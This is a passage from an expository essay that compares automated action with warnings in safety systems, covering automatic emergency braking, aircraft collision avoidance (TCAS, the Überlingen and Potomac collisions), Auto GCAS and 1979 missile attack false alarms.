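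In general, let *d* be the probability of danger, *h* the probability that the driver heeds a warning, *C* the cost of a crash and *F* the extra cost of a false braking. Braking is better when

*C* / *F* > ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × P("U" | S) / (P("U" | U) × (1 − *h*)).

The computer's accuracy in recognizing an inactive driver does not affect the comparison, because it changes the numbers of accidents prevented and false activations by the same proportion.

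A false braking that only jolts the passengers probably does much less than 1/340 as much harm as a crash. But if more than one false braking in 340 caused a crash as harmful as the ones the system prevents, warning the driver would be the better design on these figures.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Reducing false readings tenfold would lower it to about 34. If drivers heeded 95% of warnings instead of 70%, it would rise to about 2,000, because automatic braking would then prevent few crashes that warnings alone would not.

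A driver who hears 99 false warnings for each real one is unlikely to keep heeding 70% of them, and the less drivers trust the warnings, the stronger the case for automatic braking. But few people would tolerate a car that braked for no reason 99 times as often as it braked for a real danger. Either design would need far fewer false readings than the illustration assumes.

The computer can reduce false readings by waiting for more evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting is a particular problem for warnings, since a later warning leaves the driver less time to understand it and brake. Automatic braking can start as soon as the computer decides it is needed. A car can also do both. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a system that first tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes if the driver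 is late to do so. The warning can come early, on weaker evidence, because a false warning does little harm. By the time the car brakes, it has better evidence, which matters because braking by mistake does more harm.

### Blocking a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, a driver is about to move into the path of a faster vehicle approaching from behind. Here the driver's action is dangerous, so the protective response is to stop the lane change. The computer makes its checks in the opposite order, first looking for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checking whether the next lane is clear.

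The car can warn the driver or use one of two kinds of protection. Under hard protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while, with no override. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens slightly, but the driver can still change lanes by turning it harder. All three designs depend on the computer correctly recognizing both the driver's intention to change lanes and the danger of doing so. A warning or soft protection works only if the driver then gives up the lane change, so hard protection prevents at least as many accidents as either.

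False activations are again equally likely under every design. When the next lane is clear, a warning is a nuisance, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and hard protection prevents a proper lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan count the prevented lane change as a lost opportunity, but the harm could be much greater, because hard protection could also stop a driver from steering around an obstacle that the computer has not detected.

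The computer can also be wrong about the driver's intention. This is more likely than a mistake about braking, because the computer has to infer what the driver is about to do. If a fast vehicle is approaching but the driver does not plan to change lanes, a warning is annoying. A stiffened or disabled wheel may go unnoticed, because the driver feels it only when steering into the other lane. The automatic action is then less intrusive than the warning, provided the car does not also sound an alert.

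Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai had tested both cases in a driving simulator, with a simulated computer that made no errors. When drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action did. Drivers accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

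They offer this as a conjecture and report no acceptance scores that would show how large the difference was. The computer made no errors, so errors cannot explain the difference, though drivers may still have worried that the computer could be wrong. Drivers may also have objected specifically to having no override, which would be a reason to prefer soft protection.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that an override might also help with false braking. It would probably help less than it does with steering. In his 2011 paper, Inagaki doubted that a driver could notice that emergency braking was behaving wrongly, decide what to do and intervene, all within a few seconds.

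### Crash records from American roads

Researchers can now check part of the model against large studies of real crashes. The studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit organization, analyzes the data.

Aukema, Berman and colleagues compare warning and action most directly in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 states. Vehicles with only a forward collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 16% less often than vehicles with neither a warning nor automatic braking. The reduction was 49% for vehicles with both. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

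In the model, the benefit of warning divided by the benefit of braking equals the share of warnings that drivers heed. Dividing 16 by 49 gives a share of about a third, well below the 70% in the illustration. That share would lower the cost threshold from 340 to about 150. The estimate is rough because vehicles with only a warning may have had weaker sensors, and the crash reports include both inactive drivers and drivers who were already braking. The vehicles with automatic braking also gave warnings, so the 49% is the combined benefit of both.

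PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) extended the work to 98 million vehicles, model years up to 2023 and 16 states. Every vehicle in the study that had automatic braking also had a warning, and PARTS analysed warnings on their own for lane departures but not for front-to-rear crashes.

| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction, all crashes studied | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
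|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Running off the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Lane warning, keeping and centering | Running off the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

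Automatic braking reduced fatal or serious crashes by 41.8%. Its overall reduction in crashes has grown from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023.

The lane results show the same pattern as the braking results. Warnings did little unless the car could also steer, and even then the benefit was modest. PARTS knew which features each vehicle had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. If many drivers turn lane features off, the figures understate their effect when in use.

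The small effect of pedestrian braking shows how much automatic action depends on detection and time. A car can brake as hard for a pedestrian as for another vehicle, but its sensors may have more trouble recognizing a pedestrian, or the pedestrian may step out too late for braking to help. Aukema and colleagues found no detectable effect in their smaller dataset, so the 8.5% effect may partly reflect a larger sample and newer equipment.

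Both studies have a weakness in how they measure exposure to traffic. They lacked mileage for each vehicle, so they compared how often vehicles hit the one ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. This method assumes that automatic braking does not affect the second number, but Inagaki and Sheridan expected false braking to cause collisions from behind. If automatic braking caused more of them, the extra collisions would look like the result of more driving, and the system would appear more effective than it was.

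The error is probably small. If automatic braking increased collisions from behind by 5%, a true reduction of about 47% would appear as 49%. PARTS also cites research using actual mileage that supports this choice of comparison. But police reports leave out false braking that doesn't lead to a crash, so the studies are good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes but much weaker evidence about the harm its false alarms cause.

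False braking will matter more as automatic emergency braking becomes universal. *Autonomous emergency braking optimal coordination control strategy for commercial buses* notes that NHTSA plans to make the technology standard on all new passenger cars and light trucks by 2029. Even a very low rate of false braking would then produce many events across the fleet.

### Whether drivers will stop paying attention

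Regulators have also worried that drivers would rely on automatic braking and stop watching the road. Inagaki's 2011 paper described how this concern affected Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, industry and universities have run since 1991. The project's guidelines keep the driver in charge and require systems to allow an override. Because of the authorities' concern, carmakers at the time of the paper were presenting emergency braking as a way to reduce the damage from a collision rather than to avoid one.

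Inagaki replied that drivers rely on a system only if doing so benefits them. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, works for long periods, so a driver who relies on it can relax or think about the route. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything else. If it fails, the driver has no time to correct it. Inagaki concluded that drivers would not risk their lives by relying on it.

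This argument considers only the seconds when the car is braking. A driver who trusts the car to stop in an emergency may feel free to read a message at any point in the journey, and so benefits from relying on the system long before it activates. The crash records are better evidence because they include any crashes caused by this carelessness. Even with those crashes counted, vehicles with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as vehicles without it.

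### Does automating the action make failures worse?

A large average benefit could still hide worse performance when automation fails. Some researchers expect this pattern and call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The "degree of automation" rises when automation covers later stages of a task or has more authority at a given stage. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, the prediction is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

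Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical).

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
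| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the prediction, but results for workload and awareness varied a good deal between experiments. The method also doesn't account for effect size, since a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one.

The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, but the second figure appears to come from only two of the experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a failure. A collision warning analyses information and automatic braking chooses an action, so the finding seems to be an argument against automatic braking, though the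 small number of experiments weakens it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one of these four, worsened in another and showed no trend in the other two. An experiment with air traffic controllers found no correlation on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might help designers of simple work environments, but saw little support for applying it to complex ones.

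In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

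Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment had never failed. The automation, a computer system, guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the "failure" was a valve that did not close. The guidance kept working, and good guidance could well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. In a car, the equivalent would be a vehicle ahead stopping suddenly while the automatic brakes work properly. To test the lumberjack effect, the brakes themselves would have to fail.

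The reply raised other problems too:

- The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important, and a well-trained operator could answer partly from general knowledge without knowing the current values.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.
- With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it may have been too small to detect a difference after the failure.
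- The operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" did follow the predicted trend.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because it means the experiment is weak evidence about failures of automation. But the objection does not supply the missing evidence from experts, and Wickens and colleagues agree that it is still an open question whether the effect is relevant to complex workplaces.

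The debate has since shifted to what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and they review three aviation safety events that a narrow definition excludes. Fifteen commentaries on the article did not settle the dispute.

A more recent experiment tested a clear failure of automation, though again with students. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 participants manage simulated air traffic. For half, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided whether to act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups it handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed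 six.

Automating the action slowed people's response when the system failed. Participants with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though the proportion they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. Users of the less automated system intervened more often when there was no conflict.

In air traffic control, a delay of 12 seconds may be tolerable if the aircraft are still far apart, but a driver has much less time when the vehicle ahead stops. Emergency braking also differs from the experiment because the driver still does nearly all the ordinary braking and has to watch the road to do it, whereas the simulated controllers had handed over most of their conflicts. The loss of attention and practice that the lumberjack effect describes is therefore a greater concern for systems that steer and brake throughout a journey than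 for those that brake only in an emergency.

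## Aircraft collision avoidance: manoeuvring first and telling the controller afterwards

When an airliner climbs or descends to avoid another aircraft, it leaves the height that an air traffic controller assigned to it, and the controller needs to know. The crew must therefore manoeuvre within seconds and also report to the controller, whereas a car that brakes by itself need not report to anyone. Under international rules, the crew manoeuvres first and reports afterwards, even if the manoeuvre contradicts the controller's latest instruction.

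The manoeuvre comes from an airborne collision avoidance system, a last resort when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed. The established version is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which became mandatory for certain commercial aircraft in the United States in 1993 and in Europe in 2000. Its successor is ACAS X.

### From radio reply to advisory

According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organization, TCAS II normally sends a radio query to nearby aircraft once a second. Their transponders automatically reply by radio with the aircraft's altitude, and TCAS II calculates the distance from the delay in the reply. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. TCAS II does not use controllers' instructions or autopilot settings, so that it stays independent of the systems whose failures it has to catch.

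The computer then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. In the simplest form, this is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 36 seconds. The simple form works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, because they can be very near each other while the estimate is still long, and a small turn could then bring them together. TCAS II therefore shortens the distance before dividing. If *r* is the distance, *c* the closing speed and *D* a safety distance that depends on altitude, then

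time = (*r* − *D*² / *r*) / *c*.

At cruising height, *D* is 1.1 nautical miles. For an aircraft overtaking at 60 knots, the simple formula would reach a 35-second threshold at 0.58 nautical miles, and the modified one at about 1.4. The system raises an alert only if the other aircraft is also close in altitude, or on course to be.

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
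| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to about 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| About 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above about 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

The crew first hears a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory tells them to make a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb". To choose the direction, the computer models a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and normally selects the one that leaves more vertical distance. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance, about 600 feet at cruising height. Climbing or descending 600 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes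 24 seconds, or 29 with the pilot's reaction time, so the advisory has to come about half a minute before the aircraft would be closest.

If both aircraft carry the system, the first to choose a direction transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above", and the other has to choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses. The computers send these highly critical outputs at least once a second without either crew's approval, while a pilot reports to the controller by voice.

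EUROCONTROL estimates that TCAS II's current logic reduces the risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system. This figure is theoretical and doesn't account for imperfect tracking. ACAS X also uses the positions that aircraft broadcast from satellite navigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, reports in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* that simulations of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, had about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than simulations of TCAS II, and fewer unnecessary alerts.

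### Who is in charge during an advisory

The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds of the advisory, or within two and a half seconds if the advisory strengthens or reverses. The pilot must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over the advisory. A pilot who cannot comply must still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

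If the advisory takes the aircraft off its assigned path, the crew reports "TCAS RA" to the controller as soon as workload permits. The controller answers "Roger", stops trying to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft in the encounter apart. The advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions for perhaps half a minute, until the system announces "Clear of conflict". The crew then returns to the assigned height and reports again, and the controller resumes responsibility.

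The advisory is formally an input, since a pilot decides whether to act on it, but the rules leave the pilot so little choice that it works more like an output that the pilot carries out. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 90-120* nevertheless states that the system does not reduce a crew's responsibility or authority. Earlier guidance from the same agency, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, states that a crew that ignores a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

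One argument for such a strict rule is that following an unnecessary advisory usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board both aircraft. The other is that the two aircraft's advisories are coordinated, so a pilot who departs from one also undermines the other. In 2002 the rules did not make this clear.

### The collision over Überlingen

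On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

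| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend 1,000 ft quickly |
| 36 | Advisory to descend, which the pilot follows about 2 s later | Advisory to climb, just as the crew starts to descend | |
| 33 | | A copilot points out the advisory to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
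| 29 | | Acknowledges the second order | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | | |
| 13 | Reports a "TCAS descent" | | Does not notice the report |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster, which the copilot again points out | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew may have come close to following the advisory to climb. Six seconds after it sounded, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped steepening. One second later the controller repeated his first order because nobody had acknowledged it. The instructor acknowledged, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The copilot who twice drew attention to the advisory had no official function on that flight and was sitting behind the others. Nobody in the cockpit replied that the advisory took priority.

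The controller then warned the Tupolev of traffic at two o'clock, on its right, when the Boeing was actually at ten o'clock, on its left. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend, so he believed he had resolved the conflict and turned to an Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which he was handling on another frequency at the next workstation.

The controller did not know about the advisories because he depended on the pilots to report them. The Tupolev's crew did not report theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it was issued. The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first alert, so the captain began the manoeuvre alone. Both pilots then transmitted the report at once, which made the first part unintelligible, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus.

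Other safeguards had failed too. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice the company's management had tolerated for years. The main telephone line and the visual conflict alert on his radar screen were switched off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose system showed the danger more than two minutes before the collision, tried to phone but could not get through. An audible alert sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

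Although the controller gave his order too late to preserve the required separation, BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. A simulation also showed that the two initial advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. Each solution would have worked without the other:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends on its advisory |
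|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends on the controller's order | Separated | Collision |
| Tupolev climbs on its advisory | Probably separated | Separated |

The Tupolev's crew needed to know whether the Boeing's crew would follow the controller or the computer, not which of the two was more reliable. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, so its crew had only the computer's advisory to follow. Pilots cannot work this out in the seconds available. A rule that everyone follows the same source solves the problem in advance, even if that source sometimes gives the worse instruction.

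### How the rules and the software changed

In 2002 ICAO's documents were inconsistent. A note in a technical annex warned against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but the operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". None of the documents clearly explained what to do when an advisory contradicted a controller's instruction. The Tupolev's flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance, which BFU considered clear.

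Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller gave a conflicting instruction before or after the advisory. ICAO's provisions now require pilots to respond immediately in all classes of airspace and all weather, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule resembles pre-authorization because regulators decide before any encounter that crews may depart from a controller's instruction without asking.

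The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", but crews now leave the direction out of their report because it can reverse during the encounter. A controller can stop giving instructions without knowing the direction.

The software also had a weakness in how it reversed advisories that were not working. TCAS II could do so, for instance by changing the Boeing's advisory to a climb, but the conditions included an altitude difference of at least 100 feet in the new direction, and two aircraft descending together did not meet them. The FAA explains that the next version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic for such "vertical chase" situations. The improvement helps when one crew disobeys its advisory, but the other crew must still respond within seconds.

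### How often pilots comply

More than 20 years after Überlingen, pilots do not always fly advisories correctly. EUROCONTROL used radar recordings to assess pilots' responses to initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and required a change in vertical speed. Pilots were following 55% of these advisories correctly after eight seconds and 54% after twelve. The remaining responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction.

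The 45% includes pilots who climbed or descended in the right direction but too slowly, and others who did so too fast, which avoids the first aircraft but may bring them close to another. The advisory is calculated for a standard response, so a weaker one leaves less room. Manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory is the most dangerous response. EUROCONTROL warns that inappropriate responses can create more risk than flying without the system, because the other aircraft's advisories are based on a coordinated manoeuvre.

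Pilots fail to follow advisories for several reasons. Some misread the display or mishear the advisory, some give priority to the controller, and some think they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss them. Pilots who rely on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or at one about to respond to its own advisory. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews may also fear scrutiny from the regulator for leaving their assigned height.

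Unnecessary advisories probably add to the reluctance. In Europe, over two-thirds of resolution advisories come while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must maintain. Often one aircraft is climbing fast and its crew intends to level off 1,000 feet below another, but TCAS II does not take that intention into account and predicts a collision. EUROCONTROL tells pilots not to try to judge during an encounter whether an advisory is unnecessary, because only later analysis can establish that.

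Crews can prevent many of these advisories without making the detector less sensitive. ICAO recommends climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet when another aircraft is at an adjacent level. Many Airbus aircraft now reduce their vertical speed automatically in this situation after a traffic advisory. This small adjustment, made on early evidence, spares the crew a larger one later.

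### Sending advisories to controllers automatically

A computer could have reported the Überlingen advisories without waiting for a busy crew or a clear frequency. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link for this purpose, known as RA downlink. EUROCONTROL's *Review Of ACAS RA Downlink* (2003) had already examined whether showing advisories to controllers was feasible and useful. Some countries have since introduced such displays, but ICAO has published no provisions on how controllers should use them, and pilots still have to report by voice.

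The strongest reason for the link is that a controller who doesn't know about an advisory may give a conflicting order. In 2002, ICAO already instructed controllers not to interfere after a pilot reported an advisory, but BFU pointed out that this protection worked only if the report arrived in time. The report's main purpose is to prevent such an order, so it is most urgent when the controller is about to speak. Reporting "as soon as workload permits" can be too late, because a crew's workload is highest during the manoeuvre.

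The first objection to showing advisories on the controller's screen is delay. The information can take several seconds to arrive, depending on the radar and the ground computers, and by then the advisory may have changed. At Überlingen the controller began his first order seven seconds before the advisories, so no link could have prevented it. He repeated the order seven seconds after them, and a link might have stopped the repetition if it had reached him within that time. Even a slow link would probably have informed him before the Boeing's crew reported their advisory, but by the time of that report he was attending to another screen. The BFU doubted that he could have devised a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realized that both aircraft were descending.

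Controllers could also misread an automatic report, because it would show what the computer advised while the pilot might be doing something else. At Überlingen, the screen would have shown a climb advisory for an aircraft that was descending. With only 55% of advisories flown correctly, a controller who assumed compliance would often be at least partly wrong. Showing only that an advisory exists, as some countries do, reduces this risk and fits the controller's task, which is to refrain from interfering.

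It is also hard to decide when responsibility passes from the controller to the crew. If the controller's screen shows an advisory but the pilot has said nothing, the controller may not know whether to stay silent or intervene. When aircraft are dangerously close and no pilot has reported an advisory, EUROCONTROL advises controllers to order turns rather than climbs or descents, because turns do not contradict a vertical advisory. The same advice would suit a controller whose screen shows an advisory that the pilot has not confirmed.

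These objections are good reasons against relying on the link alone and against letting controllers direct the escape. They are weaker reasons to withhold the information, because a false or outdated message that makes a controller pause for a few seconds usually does less harm than a contrary order. The pause would matter most if a third aircraft were nearby and needed an instruction.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

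The autopilot can also fly the avoidance manoeuvre. In *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a document from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, the French air navigation service and Airbus argue that pilots often do not respond to TCAS II exactly as intended, which reduces its safety benefits. Airbus has a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot, and they propose extending it to all aircraft with TCAS.

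With this function, the autopilot can stay on and fly the advisory while the pilot monitors it, or the pilot can fly by hand, following guidance on the display. The autopilot begins the manoeuvre within three to five seconds and aims for the required vertical speed, with a small margin in most cases. Airbus fits the function to all its A350s and A380s and to newly built A320s and A330s. In September 2021, about a third of the A320-family aircraft and A330s in operation had it enabled.

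The case for automatic action is stronger here than in a car, because a pilot who complies adds little judgement to the advisory and the other aircraft depends on a standard response. However, a false advisory would also move the aircraft unless the pilot intervened. Faulty equipment has occasionally caused TCAS II to identify an aircraft's own transponder as an intruder. Automation adds less risk than it might seem, because pilots cannot recognize a false advisory in flight and already have orders to follow it. The crew still reports the manoeuvre to the controller, and has more attention to spare for doing so.

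### Auto GCAS: taking control at the last moment

Fighter aircraft use a different kind of automatic protection against hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on American F-16s in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back to the pilot.

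Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a system that intervened half a minute ahead would make their work impossible. Its developers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The pilot can override the system. TCAS II cannot wait as long, because an airliner needs time to gain height and its pilot has to respond first. Auto GCAS also has a simpler problem, since the ground does not manoeuvre and there is no second crew to coordinate with.

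The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. That count leaves out how often the system intervened needlessly, but in one case in 2016 the need is hard to dispute. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. A warning could not have helped, because the pilot was unconscious. For the same reason, a system that waits for approval would fail in the emergencies that matter most to fighter pilots.

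### Washington: no advisories near the ground

TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground. On 29 January 2025 an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the crew did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact.

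The system worked as designed. It withholds all resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. EUROCONTROL cites the danger of hitting the ground and of distracting the crew at a critical time. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, describes the limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. Below these limits, the crew gets only a warning that helps them look for the other aircraft, and they have orders not to manoeuvre on it. The warning was not enough to prevent this collision, which happened at night against the lights of a city.

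The investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. With its lower limit reduced to 300 feet, it would also have issued a resolution advisory and cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still under development, would have cut the risk by more than 50% without any change to the airliner's limits.

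These results come from one set of circumstances, in which the threat was real. They do not show how many landing aircraft a 300-foot limit would disturb at busy airports, where other traffic is often close and a sudden climb has its own dangers. So the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and to require them only if they prove safe.

The NTSB counted the limits of the alerting equipment only as a contributing factor. The causes it named included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so near a runway's approach path and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. As at Überlingen, part of a vital radio message was lost. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that part of the message.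 The helicopter's crew then said that they had the airliner in sight, and the controller left them responsible for keeping clear of it. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop a way to alert controllers and crews when one transmission blocks another.

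## Missile attack warning: when the report is the most critical output

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles usually have no way to stop an attack, so their main task is to report to their superiors, whereas an airline crew avoids the other aircraft first and tells the controller afterwards. A national leader who believes the officers' report may order a launch that nobody can recall. Miller rated the helicopter's spot report as an output of medium criticality, but a false report of a nuclear attack could help to start a nuclear war, and a report that comes too late could deprive a country of its chance to respond.

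### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the American warning chain as it then stood. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile minutes later. The data went to NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, whose computers analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the military command centre at the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

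When the data are ambiguous or threatening, officers at the four posts confer. There are three levels of conference, and each brings in more senior people.

| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
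| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Officers therefore evaluated a possible threat to the continent every three or four days, and none was an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an inquiry by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts the alert of 6 June 1980 as a fifth threat assessment conference. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places the alert below that level.

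A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have left three to seven minutes of warning. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed a president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

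### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario had entered the live system, which automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979), a White House aide, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

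An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at SAC had noticed contradictions. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts than Kimball, although he also had a reason to reassure the president.

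Test software had passed into the live display for reasons that nobody fully explained, so the National Security Archive calls it a distortion to say, as newspapers did, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD then built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks off the live system.

### June 1980: one faulty chip

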